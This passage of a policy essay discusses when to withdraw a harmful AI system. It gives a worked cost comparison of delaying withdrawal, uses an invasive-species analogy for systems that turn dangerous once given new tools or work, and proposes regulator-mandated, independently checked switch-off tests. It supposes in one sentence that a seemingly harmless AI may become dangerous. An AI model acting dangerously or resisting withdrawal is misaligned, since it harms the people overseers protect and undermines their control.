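Suppose a system does £2 million of harm a month and withdrawing it today would cost £30 million. If six months of training staff and testing substitutes would cut the cost of withdrawal to £10 million, waiting is better, because the total would be £22 million, including £12 million of harm during the delay. If nobody prepares and growing reliance raises the cost of withdrawal to £36 million over the same six months, the total would be £48 million. The danger of a cascade is therefore a good argument for delay only when the time is used to prepare for withdrawal.

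*Do globally increasing invasion rates threaten ecosystem sustainability?* (Ricciardi, 2026) reports that a change in conditions can make an invader disruptive long after it has become established. An AI system that seems harmless could similarly become dangerous when someone connects it to new tools or gives it new work, so it is sensible to keep the means of withdrawing even a system that works well.

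People's attachment to an AI system can also be mistaken for dependence on it. OpenThink's *Invasive species impact more than the environment* (2026) describes how introduced species become part of local culture, which complicates decisions about them. Similarly, people may object strongly to losing a familiar AI assistant even if they could manage without it. Their objection deserves weight, but it isn't evidence that withdrawal would set off a cascade.

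The company that sells an AI system knows the most about who relies on it, but also has the strongest interest in seeming indispensable. A regulator could require the company to publish independently checked results of switch-off tests, along with a plan for moving customers to alternatives. If the tests show that switching the system off would cause serious harm, there is a case for a staged withdrawal with a fixed end date. A company's warning that removal would be a disaster deserves little weight if it has never run such tests.
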